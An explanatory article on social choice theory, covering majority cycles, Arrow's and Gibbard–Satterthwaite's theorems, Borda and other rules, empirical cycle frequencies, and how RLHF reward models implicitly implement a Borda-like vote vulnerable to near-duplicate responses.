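# Using several evaluators without combining their preferences: the alternatives to voting and what they cost

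## What does it mean to use several evaluators without combining their preferences?

People who judge the same options often disagree, and most methods merge their preferences into one result by voting, adding up points or averaging scores. Social choice theory is the study of such methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. The field grew in the twentieth century with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions together.

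Instead of holding a vote, the chair of a divided panel can print every member's ranking side by side, report only the points on which all members agree, or pick one member by lot and follow that member's choice. Keeping the preferences separate avoids some of the failures of voting, but it often leaves the panel without an answer.

### Evaluators, preferences and judgements

An evaluator is anyone or anything that judges the options: a voter, a juror, a member of a grants panel, a paid data labeler, or an AI model that stands in for a person. A preference is an evaluator's ordering of the options by what they want or value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". As evaluations, they concern value rather than fact. They are subjective because they belong to somebody, so "Anna prefers X to Y" is a claim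 about Anna rather than a claim that X is better than Y. They are also comparative, so calling X good does not by itself express a preference.

Theorists usually assume that an evaluator's preferences are complete, meaning that the evaluator can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Real people's preferences do not always meet these conditions. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

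A judgement is an evaluator's answer to a question of fact (does this answer contain an error?) or of value (is this answer acceptable?). Preferences and judgements differ little formally, since one can always rewrite a preference for X over Y as the judgement "X is preferable to Y". In practice, it matters more whether a question has a correct answer that does not depend on whom one asks.

A profile is the full list of what each evaluator said, before anyone combines the answers. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into one collective ranking, choice or judgement. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight different profiles. For each profile, a rule has to return the first option, the second option or a tie, so there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible rules. Majority rule is one of them, and so is what theorists call a dictatorship, in which the first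 voter always gets his way. The profile doesn't determine which rule to use, so somebody has to choose one and give reasons from outside the profile.

### Eleven reviewers and three answers

Suppose eleven reviewers each rank three candidate answers (A, B and C) to the same question from best to worst. Their rankings fall into three groups.

| Number of reviewers | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
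|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

This is the complete profile. It records only the order of each reviewer's preferences, so the table would look the same whether the five reviewers in the top row found A slightly better than B or vastly better. It also leaves out the reviewers' reasons. A might be short and B thorough, and the reviewers may differ about how much they want to read, or one answer may contain a mistake that only some of them noticed.

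### Three different tasks

What to do with the table depends largely on which of those explanations holds. If the reviewers want different things, picking one answer for all of them means combining their preferences, and there is no correct ranking for the result to match. We can judge whether the procedure treated the reviewers fairly, or how many of them it left dissatisfied, but not whether it got the answer right.

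Now suppose the eleven reviewers were asked which of the three texts contains the fewest factual errors. That question has a true answer, though any of them may get it wrong. Merging their answers makes sense here for a different reason, which is that the errors of independent and reasonably competent judges tend to cancel out. If the majority was right, a reviewer in the minority has no grievance, because he was mistaken.

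The remaining task is to describe the panel's disagreement. For example, "Five of eleven reviewers put A first, and four put it last" describes the reviewers, and it is true however good or bad A is. This description doesn't overrule any reviewer, because it leaves the disagreement unresolved.

People easily confuse these tasks because the same data can be used for all three. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference for annotators, the people who label the examples from which machine-learning models learn. In the older view, every example has one true label, and an annotator's answer equals that label plus some error. The error may come from the example (an ambiguous sentence), a lasting trait of the annotator (no medical training), or the circumstances (fatigue at the end of a shift). In the newer view, the true label may differ between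 annotators, as it plausibly does when they judge whether a remark is hateful.

One of their examples is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One annotator marks it true on two separate occasions, and another marks it false both times. The claim is true, so the second annotator is consistently wrong. If the two had been asked whether a joke was offensive, they could have given the same pattern of labels without either making an error. A handful of labels therefore isn't enough to tell whether a question has one right answer or depends on the annotator. For larger datasets, Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check that estimates whether a labelling job behaves as though it had one shared truth or many individual ones. They tried their model on examples in which annotators had to say whether one sentence follows from another. Although this sounds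 like an exercise in logic, they found evidence for all the kinds of error above and for differences in how particular annotators related to particular examples.

### The four alternatives

Four methods stop short of merging preferences, and they differ in what they put out.

- Per-member reporting means publishing each evaluator's result separately. The output is a table with a row for every member.
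- The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if every evaluator does. The output is a partial ranking, with a gap wherever anyone dissents.
- Consensus sampling, an algorithm from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, draws an output from several AI models and returns it only if enough of them give it similar probability. The output is either that sample or an abstention, meaning no answer at all.
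- A random draw lets one evaluator, picked by lot, decide. The output is that one member's choice, and the literature calls the method random dictatorship.

Unlike the other methods, the consensus sampler works on probabilities rather than rankings. Its evaluators are models that can each write an answer and calculate how likely they would have been to write another model's answer. Kalai and colleagues designed it for dangers that no one can detect by inspecting the output, such as a security hole planted in a long piece of code. An answer that several separate models might equally well have produced is less likely to carry one model's hidden defect. The method is closely related to the random draw, because if it is set never to abstain, it returns a sample from one model chosen at random.

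By one definition, the unanimity rule does combine preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it, under the name of the Pareto dominance rule, among the ways of aggregating preferences, because its definition of aggregation does not require the result to rank every pair of options. Unlike a vote, though, the rule never trades one evaluator's wishes against another's. However many reviewers prefer A to B, a single one who prefers B to A leaves the pair unranked. The random draw also makes no such trade within a single decision, because the result is one person's actual preference rather than a compromise that perhaps nobody holds, but it leaves ten of eleven reviewers without a say in that decision.

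### Where the question comes up

Courts and committees have long had to choose whether to combine their members' judgements or report them separately. Before John Marshall became Chief Justice in 1801, each justice of the United States Supreme Court filed his own opinion in a case, as English appellate judges did. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Dissents in the Early Court* (2023) describes the confusion that followed. Readers had to piece together the overall result from separate opinions whose legal reasoning sometimes differed, and without a clear majority opinion it was hard to know which holding to enforce. Separate reports are an awkward final product for a court because it has to give the parties a ruling, but they suit forecasts better. The Federal Reserve's *guide to the summary of economic projections* explains a chart on which each shaded circle marks one policymaker's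 judgement of the appropriate interest rate at the end of a given year. The circles show how far apart the policymakers' judgements are, which an average would hide.

The same problem arises when many annotators label the same data and when AI models are trained on people's stated preferences. Developers often settle differences between annotators by majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that this goes wrong when experts are outnumbered or when a text has several valid readings. They cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. More is at stake with AI models, since one model may serve people who share few values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked how anyone could choose the principles for such systems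 without some people imposing their views on others.

The main technique at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has already learned to produce text writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores a response by predicting how much evaluators would like it. They then train the language model further so that its responses earn high scores. The reward model replaces the annotators at this stage because there are far too many responses for people to read. The approach is attractive because people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. By 2024 it had become the leading companies' primary way of making their language models more capable and controllable, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment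 in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024).

The standard method of fitting a reward model gives each response a single score, which leaves little room for disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as random noise around one common standard. That has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. But in an everyday example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and neither is mistaken. The reward model must still give the answer one number, so fitting it combines their preferences, even if nobody involved thinks of it as a vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly criticizes pooling because disagreement among annotators can come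 from ambiguous wording or different values, and how developers handle it determines which interpretations the model can learn from.

An annotator's recorded preference may not be a settled one, and treating annotators separately does not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in two public datasets, and counts a pair as inconsistent when the scores differ by 15 or more points. Such pairs were routine for the typical annotator, not limited to a few careless ones. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, since similar prompts are not identical. Still, Xu and Jurgens report a separate finding that annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. A table with a row for every reviewer therefore preserves answers that the reviewer might have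 changed the next day.

### How to compare the methods

Four questions let us compare these methods with voting and with each other. How much of the profile could a reader recover from the output? Does the method always produce a decision? Who can distort the outcome, such as an evaluator who misreports or the person who chose the panel or listed the options? And who is overruled, meaning that the result goes against their preference?

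In the simplest kind of vote, people choose between two options and the majority wins. With eleven voters, a six-to-five split gives the same result as a unanimous vote, so almost all the information about individual preferences is lost. If everyone votes, there is always a decision. No voter can gain by lying, because voting for the option they like less can only help that option, but whoever selects the voters has a good deal of influence. As many as five of the eleven get a result they voted against.

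## What goes wrong when preferences are combined by a vote?

With three or more options, a majority vote may not produce a decision, and evaluators can gain by lying about their preferences. The eleven reviewers' rankings of A, B and C show why.

### One profile, several winners

Suppose the panel holds a majority vote on each pair of answers. A beats B by 7 to 4, because the five reviewers who rank A, B, C and the two who rank C, A, B all prefer A. B beats C by 9 to 2, but C beats A by 6 to 5. This is called a majority cycle. Whichever answer the panel picks, a majority prefers a different one. Each reviewer's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the panel combines the rankings, as Condorcet discovered in 1785.

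A chair who knows about the cycle can obtain any result by choosing the order of the votes. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if C meets A first, B wins.

Other rules always produce a winner (apart from ties), but the winner depends on the rule. Under plurality, each reviewer names one favourite, and A wins with five votes to B's four and C's two. Instant runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice. C is dropped, both of its ballots go to A, and A beats B by 7 to 4. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and B wins.

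| Reviewers | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | B, C, A | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | 13 | 8 |

B does well here because only two reviewers put it last, while four put A last. But seven of the eleven prefer A to B, and the ballots don't settle which fact matters more. Conitzer and colleagues give a 23-voter profile in which three voting methods each pick a different winner. C wins under Borda, A under instant runoff, and B under ranked pairs, which resolves a three-way cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority.

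### Extra options and false ballots

Now suppose someone adds three clones of C (options nearly identical to it), each slightly worse, and every reviewer ranks them directly below C. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, but the Borda totals are now 41 for C, 40 for B and 27 for A, so C goes from last place to first.

C overtakes B because of the two reviewers who rank C first and B last. Their ballots used to put C two places above B, but the copies now sit between them and widen the gap to five places. C therefore gains three points relative to B on each of these ballots, or six in all, which is more than B's earlier lead of five. On the other nine ballots B is still one place above C, so B gains nothing to offset this.

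Plurality has the opposite weakness, since a clone hurts the option it resembles. If a near-copy of A attracted two of A's five supporters, B would win with four first places. Instant runoff avoids this, because the copy's ballots go to A when the copy drops out.

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem when the options are AI-written texts than when they are political candidates. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model answering the same prompt many times tends to produce a few basic answers in many paraphrases. How many versions of each answer reach the evaluators depends on sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences. Merging exact copies is easy, but deciding when two similar answers count as the same is harder.

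Reviewers can also distort the result by misreporting their preferences. In the original example with three answers, if two of A's five supporters falsely put B last, reporting A, C, B, then B loses two points, C gains two, and A wins with 12 points to B's 11 and C's 10. B's four supporters could retaliate, since they prefer C to A. If three of them put C first instead of B, then C, which came last on the honest ballots, wins with 13 points to A's 12 and B's 8.

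### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow approached the search for a better rule by listing properties that a rule ought to have and asking which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form.

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
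- **Weak Pareto.** If every evaluator prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no evaluator whose strict preferences the result always matches, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each evaluator ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. Borda fails independence because the collective order of A and B flipped when the two reviewers moved B below C, even though no reviewer had changed how they ranked A against B.

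The proof tracks which groups of evaluators can force a result. A group is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all members of the group do. The Pareto condition makes the whole panel decisive.

The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B when everyone outside it prefers B. Let its members rank A, B, C in that order, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The result has A above B by assumption and B above C because everyone agrees on that. Since the result is a ranking, A must be above C. The outsiders may rank A and C either way, so by independence the group gets A above C whatever the outsiders think. Repeating the argument with other options covers every pair.

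The second step shows that a decisive group of two or more always contains a smaller decisive group. The eleven reviewers' profile is enough to show why. Suppose that the nine who prefer B to C are decisive, so that B ends up above C. If A also ends up above C, the five who rank A, B, C have prevailed against the other six, and by the first step those five are decisive. If A does not end up above C, it must be below B. Then the four who rank B, C, A have prevailed against the other seven on B against A, so those four are decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be split in the same way, so repeating the step eventually leaves one evaluator who is decisive alone, which violates non-dictatorship.

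This rules out an all-purpose method of turning individual rankings into a collective one, but it does not make every vote arbitrary. Pairwise majority voting gives a perfectly good ranking when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. The result also doesn't apply to methods that use information other than rankings. Asking only for a winner does little to avoid the problem, since Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules of that kind. Giving up the demand for a complete ranking does avoid it, but lets single evaluators block a comparison.

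Theorists disagree about how much this matters for democracy. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others reply that nobody should have expected a rule to meet all five conditions. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments". Social ordering has a practical defence because without it the outcome can depend on the order of the votes, as it did for the panel's chair.

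Under Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, someone can count as a dictator without controlling the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a committee member called Zelig has no views of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three, this always puts him in the majority, so the result always matches his preferences and he counts as a dictator. The example depends on a restricted set of profiles. If any profile is possible, a dictator must prevail even when everyone else disagrees, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

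### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately proved a theorem about lying, which Arrow's conditions do not cover. If a rule accepts every profile of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and lets each of at least three options win on some profile, then either one evaluator is a dictator or, on some profile, an evaluator gets a better result by misreporting.

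The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. One can build a collective ranking from a rule that nobody can manipulate by moving two options to the top of every ballot, checking which of them wins, and repeating this for every pair. That ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

Replacing Borda with instant runoff therefore doesn't end the incentive to lie. On the eleven honest ballots, C drops out and A wins. B's four supporters honestly rank B, C, A. If two of them report C, B, A instead, the first-place counts become five for A, four for C and two for B. B then drops out, its two remaining ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 6 to 5. All four supporters prefer this result to a win for A.

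The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists at some profile, not that one is often available or that an evaluator would know enough about the other ballots to find it. In the Borda example, a supporter of A who lied alone would produce only a tie between A and B, and would succeed only if the tie-break favoured A. But the information required may be modest. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) describes an experiment in which Wesley Holliday and colleagues trained neural networks to cast strategic ballots in simulated elections with up to six options and 21 voters. Large enough networks learned to profit under every rule tested, even when given only the winner of each pairwise majority vote. Some rules were more resistant to manipulation than Borda and plurality.

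The theorem also does not rule out honest voting when there are only two options, when preferences are limited to certain kinds, or when the rule chooses by chance.

### Limiting the preferences that can occur

A panel usually adopts its rule before anyone knows the members' preferences, which is why Arrow requires the rule to give a result for every possible combination of preferences. Sometimes, though, people know in advance that certain preferences won't occur. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, the rule doesn't need to handle someone who wants a smaller slice.

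The most useful restriction applies to options that lie along a line, such as answers of different lengths. An evaluator's preferences are single-peaked if they have a favourite point on the line and options get worse as one moves away from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise if all evaluators have single-peaked preferences and the number of evaluators is odd. The favourite of the median evaluator, the one in the middle when evaluators are ordered by their favourites, then beats every other option.

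Suppose A is short, B medium and C long. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A are single-peaked, but C, A, B is not, because it puts the long answer first and the medium one last. If the two reviewers who gave that ranking had chosen C, B, A instead, the median of the eleven favourites, ordered by length, would be B, and B would beat A by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2. Choosing the median favourite also removes the incentive to lie. A reviewer who wants the short answer is already counted on the short side of B, so exaggerating changes nothing, and claiming to want a longer answer can only move the median further from A.

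The rankings in a three-way cycle are not single-peaked however the answers are ordered along the line, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. A single-peaked evaluator never puts the middle of three options last, but in the original profile some reviewers put A last, some B and some C, so no answer can be in the middle.

The restriction is also hard to meet when options differ in more than one way. If the answers vary in length, accuracy and tone, the reviewers' favourites no longer fall along a line. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) note in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that with several dimensions, a secure majority winner requires a symmetrical arrangement of preferences that is very unlikely in practice.

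### Counting how strongly people feel

If A's five supporters barely prefer A to B, and B's four supporters detest A, it seems reasonable to choose B. Rankings don't record how strong these preferences are, so the panel could ask each reviewer to score the answers, then add up the scores.

Arrow rejected adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's because he saw no meaning in it. Multiplying all of one reviewer's scores by ten changes none of his choices but gives him ten times the influence on the total. Requiring everyone to use a scale from 0 to 10 prevents this, but it does not establish that one person's 8 stands for the same strength of feeling as another's.

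Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, adds some practical objections. If someone claims to prefer x to y, we can offer both and see which he takes, but there is no comparable test of how much he prefers it. Offering him gambles reveals his attitude to risk, not the strength of his preference. And when total scores decide the outcome, people have a reason to exaggerate even with only two options, which they don't have in a majority vote.

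Supporters of richer information can reply that people make rough comparisons of this kind all the time, as when a committee gives way to the one member who feels strongly. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to study what becomes possible if such comparisons are meaningful. Evaluators can also give grades such as "good" or "poor" instead of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an escape from Arrow's result, though it seems to work only to the extent that evaluators use the words in the same way.

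### Relaxing independence

Most voting theorists give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the literature's general lesson for anyone who wants to combine rankings without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes.

Arrow's independence condition has a good purpose, which is to stop spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2016 US Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Another 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, even though 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. Maskin agrees that a voting rule should prevent this, but he argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than necessary.

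Maskin's weaker condition allows the collective order of x and y to depend also on how many other options each evaluator places between them. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. Under Borda, x comes first. If the 45% change to x, y, z, then y comes first, although nobody has changed their order of x and y. This reversal violates Arrow's condition, but Maskin thinks it is sensible. A voter who ranks z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between them than one who ranks them next to each other. He proves that this holds on average, provided an observer has no prior reason to treat the three options differently.

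Maskin then shows that Borda is the only rule satisfying his weaker condition together with an unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of options, and three more technical requirements. One of these, ranking consistency, requires that if an electorate is split into groups and every group's votes produce the same strict ranking, the option at the top of that ranking also comes first when all the groups vote together. Maskin's proof assumes a continuous mass of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite numbers of voters by also requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not change the outcome too much.

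This is a serious defence of Borda, but clones are a problem for it. If the three copies of C are at the bottom of every ballot, B beats C by 46 points to 41. If they are just below C, C wins by 41 to 40. The copies haven't made anyone's preference for C over B stronger, so counting the options in between gives a false impression of intensity. Maskin's condition doesn't exclude this, because his spoilers are options that some voters rank first, and nobody ranks a copy of C first. The argument also loses its basis once somebody has filled the list with variations on one option, because the observer then has an obvious reason to treat those options differently.

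Other ways of weakening independence lead to other rules. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines alternatives to Borda, and Maskin describes one of Gendler's rules for three options that meets all his requirements except ranking consistency. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence differently and arrives at a method called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and elects whatever remains undefeated. In the eleven-reviewer example, Split Cycle ignores C's 6-to-5 win over A, so A is undefeated and wins, with or without the copies of C. Two carefully argued replacements for Arrow's condition therefore lead to different answers from the same eleven ballots.

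### Choosing by lottery

A panel caught in a cycle can also leave the choice partly to chance by using a maximal lottery, an idea that goes back to the French mathematician Germain Kreweras in 1965. The lottery's probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name one of the three answers. The player whose answer wins the majority vote between them receives the margin in points from the other player: 3 for A against B, 7 for B against C, and 1 for C against A. As in rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who can predict it, so a careful player chooses at random, giving each answer a set probability. A maximin strategy is a set of probabilities with the best guaranteed average result, whatever the opponent does. The panel uses those probabilities to draw its answer.

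Because the game treats both players alike, the best average anyone can guarantee is zero. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. The mixture breaks even against each possible choice by the opponent when:

- against A: *c* − 3*b* = 0
- against B: 3*a* − 7*c* = 0
- against C: 7*b* − *a* = 0

So *c* is three times *b*, and *a* is seven times *b*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A has a chance of 7/11, B of 1/11 and C of 3/11. A does best partly because it loses only once, by a single vote.

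When one option beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery chooses it. Copies of C would get no chance and leave the other probabilities unchanged, so the method also avoids the clone problem. But the result is less predictable, since two panels with identical ballots may get different answers, and the Borda winner would have only a one in eleven chance of being chosen. The method also still combines preferences, because the probabilities come from weighing one group of reviewers against another. It doesn't fully remove the incentive to lie either. Gibbard proved in 1977 that among lotteries that respect unanimity, only drawing a single evaluator at random does that. Some randomness may suit AI models, which already vary their responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question, randomness could even be fairer than always giving the same answer.

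### How often majorities form cycles

The theorems prove that troublesome profiles exist, but only data can show how common they are. Researchers usually look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked four collections of ranked ballots for such winners.

| Ballots | Contests | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
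| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | about 26% |

Both American cases were real cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the margins around the cycle were 299, 557 and 46 votes.

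Surveys suggest that cycles are at least as rare in national politics. Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and turned the ratings into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets of three options. They treated each country as a single district and assumed that the ratings were sincere, but the result held when they resampled the data, added random noise to the ratings and filled in missing answers differently.

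Their explanation is that voters' preferences are roughly single-peaked. Few electorates meet the condition exactly, but people tend to rate a party lower the further it is from them politically, and they seldom put a centrist party last. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties with the closest contest.

There is less reason to expect this of a small panel judging things that don't fall on a left-to-right scale. The internet polls are closer to such a panel than a national election is. The polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. The 26% figure probably overstates how often cycles occur, because a tie between two options can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common when few people vote. The type of question also matters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World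 Elections* (2022) found a strict Condorcet winner in 86% of its whole collection, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities.

Voting rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. Barbaro and Kurella found that 6.6% of Borda winners were not Condorcet winners. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten each of his two rivals head to head. But he had the fewest first-place votes, so instant runoff eliminated him first and the Democrat Mary Peltola won the seat.

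## Does training an AI model on human feedback hide a vote?

When developers fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, its scores follow roughly the same order as a Borda count. Under idealized conditions the order is identical, and the reward model then has Borda's weaknesses too.

### Turning comparisons into scores

To get scores from the annotators' comparisons, developers assume that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores. Halpern and colleagues give the most widely used version, the Bradley–Terry formula, in which *r*(x) is the score of response x:

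P(x beats y) = σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

The function σ turns a gap of any size into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Each comparison then carries a penalty called the logistic loss, which is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other response. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response is ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. Training adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible.

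The formula gives each response one score, whoever is judging. If all the comparisons came from one slightly inconsistent person, the fitted scores would be a reasonable estimate of that person's preferences. When they come from many annotators who want different things, the scores don't describe any one annotator's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the user whose preferences would match the scores "mythical".

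### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the connection between RLHF and voting in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The proof assumes that there are enough comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, to reveal the share *p*(x, y) of annotators who prefer x to y. It also assumes that training can give every response any score.

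1. Take one pair and write *d* for *r*(x) − *r*(y). The average penalty is −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(*d*)). If we raise *r*(x) slightly, this changes at the rate σ(*d*) − *p*, which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share.
2. At the best fit, these rates must add up to zero over all the pairs that include x. So the predicted wins of x, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. The actual wins are x's Borda count divided by the number of annotators.
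3. Now add ½ to both sides, as if x also met itself and tied. The predicted total becomes *F*(*r*(x)), where *F*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(z)) over every response z. This function is the same for all responses, and it increases with *t*. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

In the eleven-reviewer example, A wins 7 of 11 comparisons against B and 5 of 11 against C, or 12 out of 22. B wins 13 out of 22 and C wins 8. These are the Borda totals from before, divided by 22, so the fitted reward puts B first. Solving the equations gives scores of about 0.25 for B, 0.12 for A and −0.37 for C. (Only the gaps matter, so the scores can be shifted to add up to zero.)

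| Pair | Reviewers who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 64% | 47% |
| B over C | 82% | 65% |
| A over C | 45% | 62% |

The fitted scores reverse two of the three majorities. More data would not help, because the majorities form a cycle and no set of scores can match a cycle.

The last stage of RLHF can magnify small gaps between scores. Developers train the language model to score well, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, this multiplies each response's original probability by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model originally wrote A, B and C equally often and β is 10. After training, it writes B about 77% of the time, A 22%,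 and C almost never, although seven of the eleven reviewers prefer A to B.

Some developers replace the annotators' individual labels with the majority's label before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this apparent data-cleaning step changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland's, which ranks each option by how many head-to-head majority contests it wins. A, B and C each win one contest, so this reward model would give all three the same score.

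Actual training doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, since annotators see only a few of the possible pairs and a neural network can't give every response an independent score. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on artificial data and found that the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count even when that count differed from average utility. A real reward model can fairly be described as roughly Borda, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

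Borda isn't a bad rule, even if it was chosen by accident. It tends to pick responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, though the usual complaint is that this rewards blandness.

### When annotators follow different instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model has no information about. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator was following. They tested the effect of the instruction on reward models built from language models.

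Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole set, with no labels showing which instruction applied to which comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

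| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model is safe but no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The combined model does well on helpfulness, but in a quarter of cases the helpfulness of a harmful answer outweighs the harm. That trade-off came from adding up two sets of judgements made for different purposes, and nobody chose it.

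They propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that people judge very differently gets a wide range. Developers can then rank responses by the bottom of the range, so that a response with a high average but a bad worst case ranks low. One version cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. These figures come from tests of the reward models, not of chatbots trained with them.

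### Near-duplicate responses

Three copies of C were enough to lift it from last place to first in the Borda count, so we should expect copies to disturb a reward model too. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that copies can. They call a method robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any score. The standard method fails this test no matter how similar the two responses are.

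Procaccia and colleagues also tested this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. When the researchers trained a reward model on the original set, descriptions about romance had the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the set and trained the reward model again, descriptions about art had the highest average, although the simulated annotators' tastes had not changed.

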